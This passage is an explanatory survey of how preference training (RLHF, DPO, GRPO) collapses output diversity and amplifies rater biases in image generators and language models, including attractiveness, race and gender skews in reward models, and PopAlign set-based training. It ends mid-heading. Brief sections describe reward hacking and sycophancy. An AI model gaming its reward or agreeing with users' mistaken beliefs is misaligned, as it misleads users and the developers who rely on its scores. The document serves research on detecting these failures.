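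Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the distortion remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences practically disappear, preference collapse. In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer, and training without any penalty produces that answer every time. The penalty makes that answer less frequent but doesn't restore the original 51%. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the formula gives the preferred one a probability of 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

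Xiao and colleagues also measured the mismatch in two small language models as the KL divergence between the trained model and its reward model's preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. Standard RLHF gave 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. Changing the objective with a penalty designed to match the preferences reduced the divergence to 1.57 and 0.68, but much of the mismatch remained.

It's debatable how much of this amplification is a fault. If 80% of raters choose the sharper of two photographs and the rest click carelessly, a fifth of the model's output shouldn't be blurred. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about their training data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably in large part through random error. Giving the majority extra weight removes some of that noise. But careless clicks and real differences in taste both affect p, and the objective treats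 them the same way.

### The doctors at different values of β

The table uses the same formula to calculate what would happen to the 6% of SDXL's pictures of doctors that appeared to show women. It assumes that pictures of men and women score alike except for the raters' preference about gender. No one has measured these figures in a trained generator.

| Raters who prefer the woman's picture | Women at β = 1 | Women at β = 0.1 | Women at β = 0.01 |
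|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 51% | 6% | 9% | 78% |
| 55% | 7% | 32% | over 99.99% |
| 57% | 8% | 52% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 9% | 79% | over 99.99% |
| 65% | 11% | 97% | over 99.99% |

If raters are indifferent to gender, women stay at 6% of the doctors whatever the value of β, so neutral feedback preserves an existing skew. Once raters lean even slightly one way, the result depends heavily on the size of the lean. At β = 0.1, women make up a third of the doctors if raters prefer them 55% of the time, and nearly four-fifths if raters prefer them 60% of the time.

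Ordinary samples of raters can't measure a preference that precisely. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 choices between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman, and 57% favour the woman. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the true preference could be anywhere from 54% to 60%. At β = 0.1, the final share of women could then be anywhere from 24% to 79%. Only 11% of random pairs from this generator contain one man and one woman, so the developer would need nearly 9,000 comparisons to collect those 1,000 choices.

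A developer could instead produce an even split by setting β to the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference odds, a condition given by GX-Chen and colleagues. They checked it in a small simulation with two high-reward modes. The condition predicted that the less common mode would overtake the other as β fell below 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. With a 60% preference, the required β is 0.147 for the doctors and 0.088 for an occupation where the reference model draws only 1% women. Where women are already at 75%, as among the 16 "underwriter" images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, no value of β gives an even split while raters favour women. One β for all prompts would therefore leave women below half in some occupations and above half in others.

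(These values of β assume a reward on the Bradley-Terry scale. The 0.01 that Liu and colleagues used isn't comparable, because their reward model has a different scale and GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group.)

Preferences between single images are therefore an unstable way to control the proportions of different kinds of images in a set. The calculation doesn't depend on the reward model being biased. Such bias would be a separate cause of skew.

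### Turning the penalty around

One proposed explanation for collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF normally penalizes KL(generator ‖ reference model), known as reverse KL, which averages over the generator's own outputs. Forward KL swaps the two distributions, so it averages over the other distribution's outputs and becomes large when the generator rarely produces something common among them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on reasoning language models, states the common view that matching a target by reverse KL makes a model concentrate on one mode, while forward KL makes it cover them all.

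GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that the direction of the divergence determines how many peaks a model covers in reinforcement learning. It does when the model is too simple for its target. A single bell curve can't fit a distribution with two peaks, so it either settles on one or stretches across both, depending on the direction. A flexible model can reproduce both peaks under either direction, so it matters more whether the objective's own best solution has more than one peak.

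With a forward-KL penalty, the best solution is

β π_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, so the doctors would remain 6% women if raters were indifferent. Unequal rewards still favour the majority, though less severely. In the example with an 80% preference and equal reference odds, the majority's choice takes 96.5% of the output at β = 0.1, compared with 99.9999% under reverse KL, and 99.6% at β = 0.01. So forward KL does protect minorities to some extent. It doesn't make the shares easier to control, however: with a 57% preference and β = 0.1, women would make up 68% of the doctors instead of 52%.

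According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, both directions of the KL penalty tend to specify a target concentrated on one high-reward region "under common settings", such as a weak penalty. But GX-Chen and colleagues also found values of β at which either direction leaves several modes.

The older view may still apply where a model cannot represent its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that earn a reward of 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. Ideally, the trained model would produce all the valid outputs of the original model in their original proportions, but a real network may be unable to do so. Among the imperfect alternatives, a small β favours the one that produces valid outputs even slightly more often, however little its outputs vary.

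Suppose a varied generator is valid 98% of the time and has a divergence of 1 from the reference model, while a repetitive one is valid 99.9% of the time and has a divergence of 5. The repetitive one scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.005. The paper describes collapse under these conditions as a qualitative prediction and doesn't establish how often real networks meet them.

### Small probabilities are not variety

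*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains language models that check reasoning step by step, appears to prove the opposite, that the generator cannot collapse onto one or a few outputs. If the reference model gives every possible output some probability, so does the best solution, because an exponential is never zero.

The premise is correct, but the conclusion holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. In the 80% example at β = 0.1, the minority's choice keeps a probability of about one in a million, so only about one in 10,000 sets of 100 outputs would include it. That mode has disappeared by any measure of coverage a user would care about. Training is also unlikely to restore it, because reinforcement learning uses the outputs that the generator samples.

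A strong enough penalty can still preserve variety, as it did for Liu and colleagues' images. Korbak and colleagues were thus right that the penalty can prevent the total collapse caused by maximizing reward alone. Whether enough variety remains depends on β, the reward gaps and the reference model.

### Collapse beyond the best solution

Training can also narrow a model further in practice than the formula predicts. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. The best solution would have kept the original model's mix of the two. With ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, across several values of β and random seeds. Most settled on 1, which the original model had favoured. The target doesn't easily explain the few that settled on 2, which suggests that chance events during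 training also mattered.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a mechanism that could narrow a model's output. It analyses an idealized model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and follows the gradient of average reward. The update to each outcome's score is the outcome's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.2. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The common one gets an update of 0.12 and the rare one 0.04. The gap between their probabilities widens, which makes the next update even more unequal.

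The resulting collapse is not inevitable in most practical cases, although Sinha and colleagues call it that. Their theorem applies only when average reward is the whole objective, and a KL penalty pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model. In the example above, the effect also fades as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages approach zero. Collapse can still matter within an ordinary training run. In their experiments on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness.

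Rare kinds of images are at a similar disadvantage. If 6% of a model's images of doctors show women and GRPO samples them in groups of 24, about 23% of the groups will contain no woman, so training on those groups can't reinforce images of women.

### How much variety language models lose

Researchers had noticed the loss of diversity before they had this theory. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared language models before and after RLHF. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), they found that diversity fell for summaries, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but did not meaningfully change for instruction following.

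In a case similar to the doctor images, Slocum and colleagues trained the language model Mistral-7B with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories often repeated the doctor's name, gender and family relationship. In both examples they print, Dr. Amelia looks after her ailing father.

In a larger study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tried to find which training stage reduces diversity. They used Olmo 3, a family of language models with public training data and a saved copy from each stage. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero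 models went straight from the original model to reinforcement learning. The figures show how much the average difference in meaning between answers changed, as a percentage of the original model's average.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

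The largest losses in variety came before any preference training. DPO was the only stage that used preferences, and it removed 4 points in one case and 23 in the other. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty and rewarded answers that a program could check. Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data, because the Think examples came from only two other models. But the Instruct models started from the Think models' supervised stage and then recovered some variety, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training order.

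The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity, even though the best solution without a penalty puts all probability on the highest-reward answers. Real training stops well short of that solution. Some of the remaining diversity came from mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models were right on the first try only 49–61% of the time, compared with 93% for Think.

Losing wrong answers is an improvement, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone. By this measure, 83% of the loss of diversity remained on a test of following precise formatting instructions, and 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

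Creative writing improved greatly in quality but lost much of its variety. A language model acting as judge preferred the new stories to the original model's over 97% of the time, but the Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of different outputs, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 among 16 stories. The wording became more varied even though the content became less varied, so a count of distinct phrases could have shown an improvement.

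Reinforcement learning on a preference reward model can have a much milder effect. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests, using GRPO and the similar algorithm RLOO. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, or around 12%, and the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed. The near-total dominance that the formula permits therefore poorly predicts the result of any particular training run.

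### Losing the alternatives on request

A narrow default matters less if users can ask for something else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training also damages a model's ability to follow such requests. They took questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one from each side of a cultural divide such as individualism and collectivism, and trained language models to favour one side. They used six divides and a separate run for each side, for a total of twelve runs per model. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, but DPO only to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only to Llama-3.1.

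Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. They also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. When they failed to follow it on multiple-choice questions, they gave the trained side's answer regardless of which side the prompt requested. This ability declined under all three methods, even on topics absent from the training data. In DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty led to a greater decline after the same number of training steps, as expected from the role of β. The models kept the ability longer in free-form answers, but it declined there too with further training.

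In most of the failures, the models could no longer identify which of the two answers expressed the requested view, so they hadn't simply become unwilling to give the other answer. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama-3.1 models to identify the right answer, and the share of questions on which the models followed both instructions rose from near zero to over 90%. Their defaults mostly stayed the same. The identification task was worded similarly to the instructions, which may explain part of the recovery.

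The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, so we can infer little about commercial models from the size of the loss. The experiments also concern text, so they don't show whether an image generator trained to favour one kind of doctor would stop following the prompt "a female doctor". Li and colleagues' test with prompts that name a gender could answer that.

### Models that vary too much

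Some language models instead produce too much variety. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people using collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same question match. For the perceived gender of SDXL's doctors, it is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.89, compared with 0.5 for the target of an even split. The ratio of model to target is therefore 1.77. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and one below 1 means too much.

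Four small Gemma and Qwen models answered three large opinion surveys, each responding as a member of a given demographic group. Three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers were too uniform, while the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, the comparison used structural similarity instead of exact matches, and the median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were too alike, and both Qwen models wrote programs that varied more than those of human programmers.

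Supervised fine-tuning on human answers corrected both errors. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. The programming ratios also moved towards 1, from both above and below. Small amounts of data could increase the error, however. The ratio for the model that had started closest to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back towards 1.

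Skobelev and colleagues proved that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. Supervised fine-tuning reduces that divergence directly, so with enough data the gap has to shrink. More preference data isn't guaranteed to shrink it, because the optimum of the preference objective may itself be too narrow.

The correction needs examples in the right proportions. Surveys supply them, but for "a doctor" a developer would first have to choose a target composition and then collect pictures that match it. The developer couldn't use the collision probability to check that choice, since it would be the same for 94 women and 6 men as for 94 men and 6 women.

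## What raters and reward models favour

At β = 0.1, a 57% preference for pictures of women would raise the share of women among SDXL's pictures of doctors from 6% to about half. When raters compare two pictures for quality, they may favour some kinds of faces without noticing it, and the training objective amplifies any such preference that the reward model learns. The raters' instructions can strengthen or weaken their preference.

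### What the datasets asked raters to judge

Much of the open research on image generators relies on a few public collections of comparisons. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected its comparisons through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The users were volunteers from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit who had no criteria beyond their own preference. By the time of the paper, 6,394 of them had made 968,965 choices. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on generators that need only a few denoising steps, still used a later version of the Pick-a-Pic dataset, with 851,293 pairs.

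These volunteers knew what picture they had in mind, which makes their choices realistic but hard for anyone else to predict. Friends and colleagues whom Kirstain et al. asked to guess the users' choices were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for random guesses. PickScore, the reward model trained on the data, reached 70.5%. Compared with an image-text model not trained on the data, it often scored the prettier image higher, sometimes even when that image matched the prompt less well.

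The volunteers also usually preferred images made with a guidance setting of 9 to those made with a setting of 3. Higher guidance reduces variety, which the voters had no way to judge, so a developer who chose the setting from these votes would get less varied images.

The Human Preference Datasets (HPD) began with choices by Discord users. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 people without special training in art for the second version, described in *Human Preference Score v2*. In most of the data, one person ranked four images of the same prompt, which gives six comparisons. The researchers told raters to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" first, and to use the match to the prompt only when two images were about equally appealing. For example, when the prompt was a cat with two horns, raters had to rank a clean picture of a cat with elf ears above a blurred and distorted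 alternative.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of the dataset, HPDv3. Raters qualified by agreeing with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair on its match to the prompt, aesthetic quality and coherence. Ma and colleagues trained their reward model, also called HPSv3, only on pairs with at least 95% confidence in the raters' shared choice. This filter removes careless answers, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ. Such pairs would have taught the reward model to give both images similar scores. Ma and colleagues did not record the raters' age, ethnicity or cultural background, so no one can check whose shared taste the remaining pairs represent.

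The annotators for ImageRewardDB received the most detailed instructions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*ImageReward*, 2023) hired them through a data-labelling company. For each of 8,878 prompts, an annotator scored the images from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity, and then ranked them. Fidelity meant drawing things correctly, so a unicorn should have only one horn. Fidelity and harmlessness usually took priority over the match to the prompt. Beauty wasn't a main criterion, although the description of a top fidelity score mentions "beautiful and coordinated pictures".

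Xu and colleagues' form also had a box for images that demean a protected group or show it as inferior or superior, and their analysis found none. That is little evidence of balance, because a hundred pictures of male doctors can all pass this check. None of these datasets includes raters' judgments of whether a set of images was varied.

Raters often disagree. In ImageRewardDB, two annotators agreed on about 65% of comparisons. If this disagreement is random, much of it averages out over hundreds of thousands of choices. But a slight preference that most raters share remains, and the reward model learns it more precisely with more data.

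### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) looked for a shared preference of this kind in 47 people recruited online. Each participant ranked 20 groups of four faces. The researchers described the faces as AI-generated, though half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated the same faces for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity on a scale from 0 to 100.

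The main test compared only the two real photographs in each group, since neither could contain generator errors. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were told to judge aesthetics (p = 0.0006) or fidelity (p = 0.0018). Rankings also rose with trustworthiness, though the evidence for this was weaker. They had no significant link with familiarity.

Asking about fidelity reduced the effect of attractiveness (p = 0.028), but the evidence for this reduction is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. The test was one-sided, covering only a stronger effect under the aesthetic instruction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive. People who took longer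 over the survey showed less bias, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Mannering and colleagues then used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard. Public leaderboards such as LMArena collect votes between pairs of images and convert them into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The first simulation compared less attractive real faces (average attractiveness rating 34.1) with more attractive generated faces (67.9). Over 10,000 runs, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of votes. The real faces would have won if realism had decided the votes. In the reverse case, the real faces were more attractive, by 63.5 to 53.7, and led by only 12 points.

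The researchers built these teams to show how attractiveness could affect a leaderboard, and they say that the simulation doesn't measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is. Real leaderboards also include many prompts without faces. A leaderboard's operator could check for the problem by recomputing the ratings without portraits and seeing whether the order changes.

### From raters to reward models

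To test whether reward models had learned the same preference, Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity faces and used an image editor to change one attribute at a time, such as age, hair or attractiveness. Editing 40 attributes at four strengths each produced 16,000 pictures. The table shows how strongly five preference models' scores correlated with the strength of the attractiveness edit and of some other edits.

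| Preference model | Attractiveness | Strongest other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34 |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation in every preference model except ImageReward. It wasn't among the five strongest in either of the controls Mannering and colleagues used, which were CLIP, on which several preference models build, and an aesthetic predictor. This suggests that the pattern came from the preference data. More detailed captions usually weakened the correlation with attractiveness, and for ImageReward they removed it.

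An edit meant to change attractiveness may also change other things, such as picture quality. In each of two separate collections of real photographs, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels. That correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores, so attractiveness matters, but most of the variation comes from other factors.

ImageReward's weaker bias is consistent with the experiment with the two instructions, since its annotators had to focus on fidelity. Mannering and colleagues also point out that these annotators scored each image before ranking it, which may have made them look more carefully. But ImageReward also differs from the other models in its prompts, raters and network, so comparing the finished models can't show that the instructions caused the difference.

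### Generators that follow the score

Mannering and colleagues next trained two generators on preference scores, Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a smaller faces-only model on PickScore, each for three passes through the training data. In both cases, the faces became more attractive on average, according to a classifier trained on human ratings. They also became younger and more female. The researchers then compared 1,000 faces from the smaller model before and after training, using the same starting noise. Many of the faces that a classifier had labelled non-white before training were labelled white afterwards.

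They also used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise the picture's score. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α's pictures at first matched the prompt, with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimization for HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87, and the preference score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the pictures no longer matched the prompt.

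A developer can repeat this test by requesting faces that the score discourages, such as unattractive, old or plain ones, before and after training. Ordinary prompts would show the loss of control less clearly, since users might see the more attractive faces as an improvement.

### Adjusting the question or the score

Mannering and colleagues' results suggest asking raters about fidelity instead of personal taste, although this reduces the bias without removing it. They also propose experimenting with time limits and collecting separate ratings for different qualities. None of this helps with data that already exists, so they also developed a correction for the scores:

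adjusted score = original score + a × attractiveness + b

A classifier estimates how attractive each face is. The researchers choose a and b to make the adjusted score depend as little as possible on attractiveness, while changing the scores as little as possible. If a reward model gives attractive faces higher scores, a is negative and cancels part of that advantage.

They tested the adjustment on 50,000 faces from five generators, using four preference models. The original correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, well below those for the edited faces, and the adjustment reduced all of them to 0.11 or less. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The weakest original correlations were mostly for FLUX.2, one of the newer generators, so the size of the problem depends on the generator as well as the reward model.

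The correction relies on an attractiveness classifier that reproduced people's yes-or-no labels only 81% of the time and reflects the tastes of the people who supplied them. Developers have to turn the correction off when a prompt asks for an attractive person. The test used scores of existing pictures, so it doesn't show what a generator would produce after training on the adjusted scores.

### Race and gender in the scores

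In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to test how reward models affect perceived race and gender. They used three fast generators and prompts for 15 occupations, and no prompt specified race or gender. For each occupation, they searched for starting noise that produced a person from a particular group, such as a Black woman for "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They then optimized the noise for each reward model in turn and recorded whether the person's apparent race or gender changed.

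Each picture was labelled by comparing it with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. After optimization for ImageReward or HPS, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people had their label change to "White". Among all pictures of non-White people, the label changed to "White" for 76.1% with ImageReward, 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP. Almost all pictures first labelled "White" kept that label.

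The direction of the drift depended on the score, so general instability can't fully explain it. If the pictures drifted only because any change to the carefully chosen noise sent them back to the generator's usual output, lowering the score should have had the same effect as raising it. When Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the optimization in reverse, to lower the score, the pictures mostly kept their non-White labels. With HPS and ImageReward, some pictures of other groups changed to Black.

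In a second experiment, the prompts named a gender and sometimes a race and an everyday activity, such as riding a bike. Optimizing for PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. Visible skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some unsafe images remained in Pick-a-Pic despite their filters. These images may have contributed to PickScore's result, but neither study establishes that link.

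The two studies found opposite changes in gender. In Mannering and colleagues' portraits, optimization for HPSv2.1 changed 61 faces from male to female and 3 from female to male. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' pictures of occupations, optimization for ImageReward changed the label of more than 39% of the women to male. The studies used different reward models and prompts, so both results can be correct. A developer who tests only portraits could conclude that training favours women and miss the opposite effect in pictures of people at work.

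### Scores that follow the workforce

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used reward models to score existing sets of pictures that showed different people in nearly the same scene. For occupation prompts, the difference in score between women and men correlated with the share of women in that job in the United States. The models tended to give higher scores to whichever gender held most of the jobs in an occupation. The only exceptions were a substantial number of majority-women jobs in which men scored higher.

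The effect was weaker in pictures that showed uniforms and workplaces. One explanation is that a plain face gives the reward model little evidence about the occupation, so gender has more influence on the score. HPS and ImageReward also ranked pictures of White people highest on average and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for negative descriptions such as "a dishonest person". An association between White people and good qualities therefore does not fully explain the pattern.

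If reward scores follow employment figures by favouring the more common gender in each occupation, they do not give a developer images that match the workforce. Suppose that 30% of the people in an occupation are women, and the generator already draws women 30% of the time. If pictures of men score 0.1 higher and β is 0.1, the best generator under the training objective draws women only 14% of the time.

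These results come from optimizing an image while it is being generated, not from fine-tuning the generator itself. ReNO can push one image much further than training with a KL penalty would push a whole generator. Mannering and colleagues' fine-tuning with PickScore also turned non-white faces white, but only in one small model trained on celebrity faces. Fine-tuning can therefore probably cause this kind of drift, but the 80% figure shouldn't be used to predict how much would occur in a commercial generator.

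Classifiers assigned all the labels, and some have the same flaws as the systems under test. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a version of CLIP to label race and gender, and CLIP was also one of the models they optimized for. Their matched pictures sometimes differed in small details such as earrings or facial hair. They also note that the fast generators have their own biases.

Developers can check for this problem before training by scoring matched pictures of different people and comparing each group's average score. After training, they can generate images from the same prompts and starting noise as before and count how many labels changed in each direction. A second classifier, or a person checking a sample, would show whether the pictures themselves had changed or only the first classifier's labels.

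### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

The unattractive faces that became attractive are an example of reward over-optimization. The score kept rising after the quality it was meant to measure, the match to the prompt, had begun to fall. Researchers also call this reward hacking, particularly when a generator raises its score through an obvious trick.

Ma and colleagues found such tricks when they trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on four reward models, using a method similar to GRPO. After 300 rounds of training on HPSv2, the images often contained meaningless accessories, objects that weren't in the prompt, and decorative spots of light. Training on their own HPSv3 produced fewer of these. They based this comparison on sample images they chose themselves, and did not count how often the additions appeared.

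Over-optimization can also remove variety without making any single picture worse, as it did when Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. Researchers can't detect this problem from the reward model's score, because training optimizes for that score.

A second reward model is a better check, but it may have learned the same preferences. Nearly half of HPSv3's training comparisons came from HPD v2, Pick-a-Pic and ImageRewardDB. If a developer trains a model using PickScore and checks it with HPSv3, both scores could rise together because both reward models learned from Pick-a-Pic data.

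It is safer to save successive copies of the generator during training and have people compare their images without knowing which copy is newer. If the reward keeps rising but people no longer prefer the newer images, over-optimization has probably begun. The comparison should include whole groups of images for each prompt and a measure of variety.

### Agreement and familiarity

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the training of the policy. These categories are still useful for locating a fault, although one fault can affect all three. For example, the preference for attractive faces starts with the raters, appears in the reward model's scores and then changes the generator.

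Sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with what a user believes even when the user is wrong, can develop in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how preference training increases this tendency. When the pressure from the reward is weak, training makes agreement more common if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that don't. This can happen even if raters don't always prefer agreement and the reward model is right about many individual answers.

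Measures of variety can miss sycophancy. If half of users hold one opinion and half hold the opposite, a model that agrees with everyone produces both answers equally often, but each user sees only the one they agree with. A developer can detect this by asking the same factual question several times, stating a different user opinion each time, and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues traced part of the loss of variety in language models to typicality bias, which is people's tendency to prefer familiar text even when an unusual answer is just as good. To counter the loss without further training, they prompted the model to list several answers with a probability for each, then sampled from the list.

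The formula for the best generator shows why this bias particularly threatens variety. Suppose the reward model rewards quality but also adds α times the logarithm of an output's probability under the reference model. Training then raises the original odds between two equally good outputs to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the odds are squared. This would reduce the share of women among SDXL's doctors from 6% to 0.4%, if "man" and "woman" are treated as the only two outputs. It would happen even if raters had no opinion about gender, as long as they preferred what is already common.

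It is unclear whether typicality bias is this strong for images. Mannering and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity and rankings, but this is weak evidence against it because a familiar face is not the same as a typical picture. A developer could test for the bias directly by collecting common and rare kinds of image for the same prompt, asking people to match them for quality, and checking whether the reward model still scores the common kind higher.

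## Training on judgements of whole sets

In 2024, Li and colleagues built PopAlign, which replaces the single image in standard preference training with a set of images, so that feedback can favour a particular mix of people across the set. Other researchers have asked people which pictures look alike and used the answers to measure variety.

### From a pair of images to a pair of sets

Take two sets, X and Y, each with N images generated from the same prompt. PopAlign uses the Bradley-Terry formula as before, but with one score for a whole set:

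P(rater prefers X to Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model for sets could learn to score five men and five women above ten of either. Li and colleagues describe that version, but they trained the generator with a set version of DPO instead. As in ordinary DPO, each image contributes a reward of β × s, where s is the logarithm of its probability under the generator divided by its probability under the reference model. The generator draws its images independently, so a set's probability is the product of its images' probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The loss for a winning set X and a losing set Y is

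−log σ(β × [sum of s over X − sum of s over Y])

Summing s over the images in a set limits what the generator can learn. Suppose raters prefer a set with one man and one woman to a set of two men or two women. Ranking the mixed set above two men requires a higher s for the woman than for the man, but ranking it above two women requires the reverse. No generator that draws its images independently can satisfy both. If the generator's output is skewed towards men, all-male sets far outnumber all-female ones, so most comparisons favour women and training at first moves the output towards balance. But the recorded comparisons don't change as the generator does, so the share of women can still rise past half.

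### Labelling each image by its set

Computing this loss for a diffusion model means handling every image in both sets, and every denoising step of each image, at the same time. Li and colleagues avoided this with Jensen's inequality. Because log σ is a concave function, its value at an average is never lower than the average of its values. That gives a lower bound on the objective, which training can raise with one image and one denoising step at a time:

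log σ(γ β′ (s − μ))

In this formula, s refers to a single step, and γ is +1 if the image came from a winning set and −1 if it came from a losing one. The constant β′ absorbs the numbers of images and steps, and μ is the average of s over the current batch. Each image therefore gets the label of its set, regardless of its own quality. If a winning set of ten doctors has five women and a losing set of ten has one, pictures of women get five upward pushes and one downward, while pictures of men get five upward and nine downward.

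One can work out where such labels lead by drawing one image from a winning set and one from a losing set. Suppose winning sets are half women and losing sets have SDXL's 6%. Among the draws with one man and one woman, the woman comes from the winning set 94% of the time. Training on these draws is the same as ordinary DPO with raters who choose the woman in 94% of mixed pairs. By the formula for the best generator, women would then make up 20% of the doctors at β = 2, 50% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.5. (These values don't translate to Li and colleagues' settings, because the bound rescales β.)

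The set labels do adjust the strength and direction of the preference to the existing skew, so β = 1 gives an even split for both occupations, whereas a fixed preference for women needs a different β for every occupation. For "underwriter", with women already at 75%, the woman would come from the winning set in only 25% of mixed draws, so the labels would favour men. β = 1 gives an even split only if the losing sets come from the reference model and the winning sets have exactly the target composition.

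Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, independently derived a similar objective, mainly for language models. They average s over each set instead of adding it up, so that larger sets don't automatically produce larger rewards. With few samples, the estimate of that average is rough, and because σ is not linear, the error biases the DPO loss. They therefore also developed a version with a squared loss, which pushes the gap between the two averages towards a fixed value. Sampling error inflates the squared gap by the variance within each set divided by the number of samples, so subtracting this amount removes the bias. In a simulation, the correction helped most with small samples.

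Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for set judgements with a request for a random whole number, where 3 is no better an answer than 5. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,000 pairs of groups of numbers, labelling the evenly distributed group in each pair as the winner and the uneven one as the loser. They also report that diffusion models trained on group comparisons showed less gender and race bias than those trained on single-sample comparisons. In both this experiment and PopAlign, the researchers knew which set should win before they generated it.

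### How PopAlign made its training pairs

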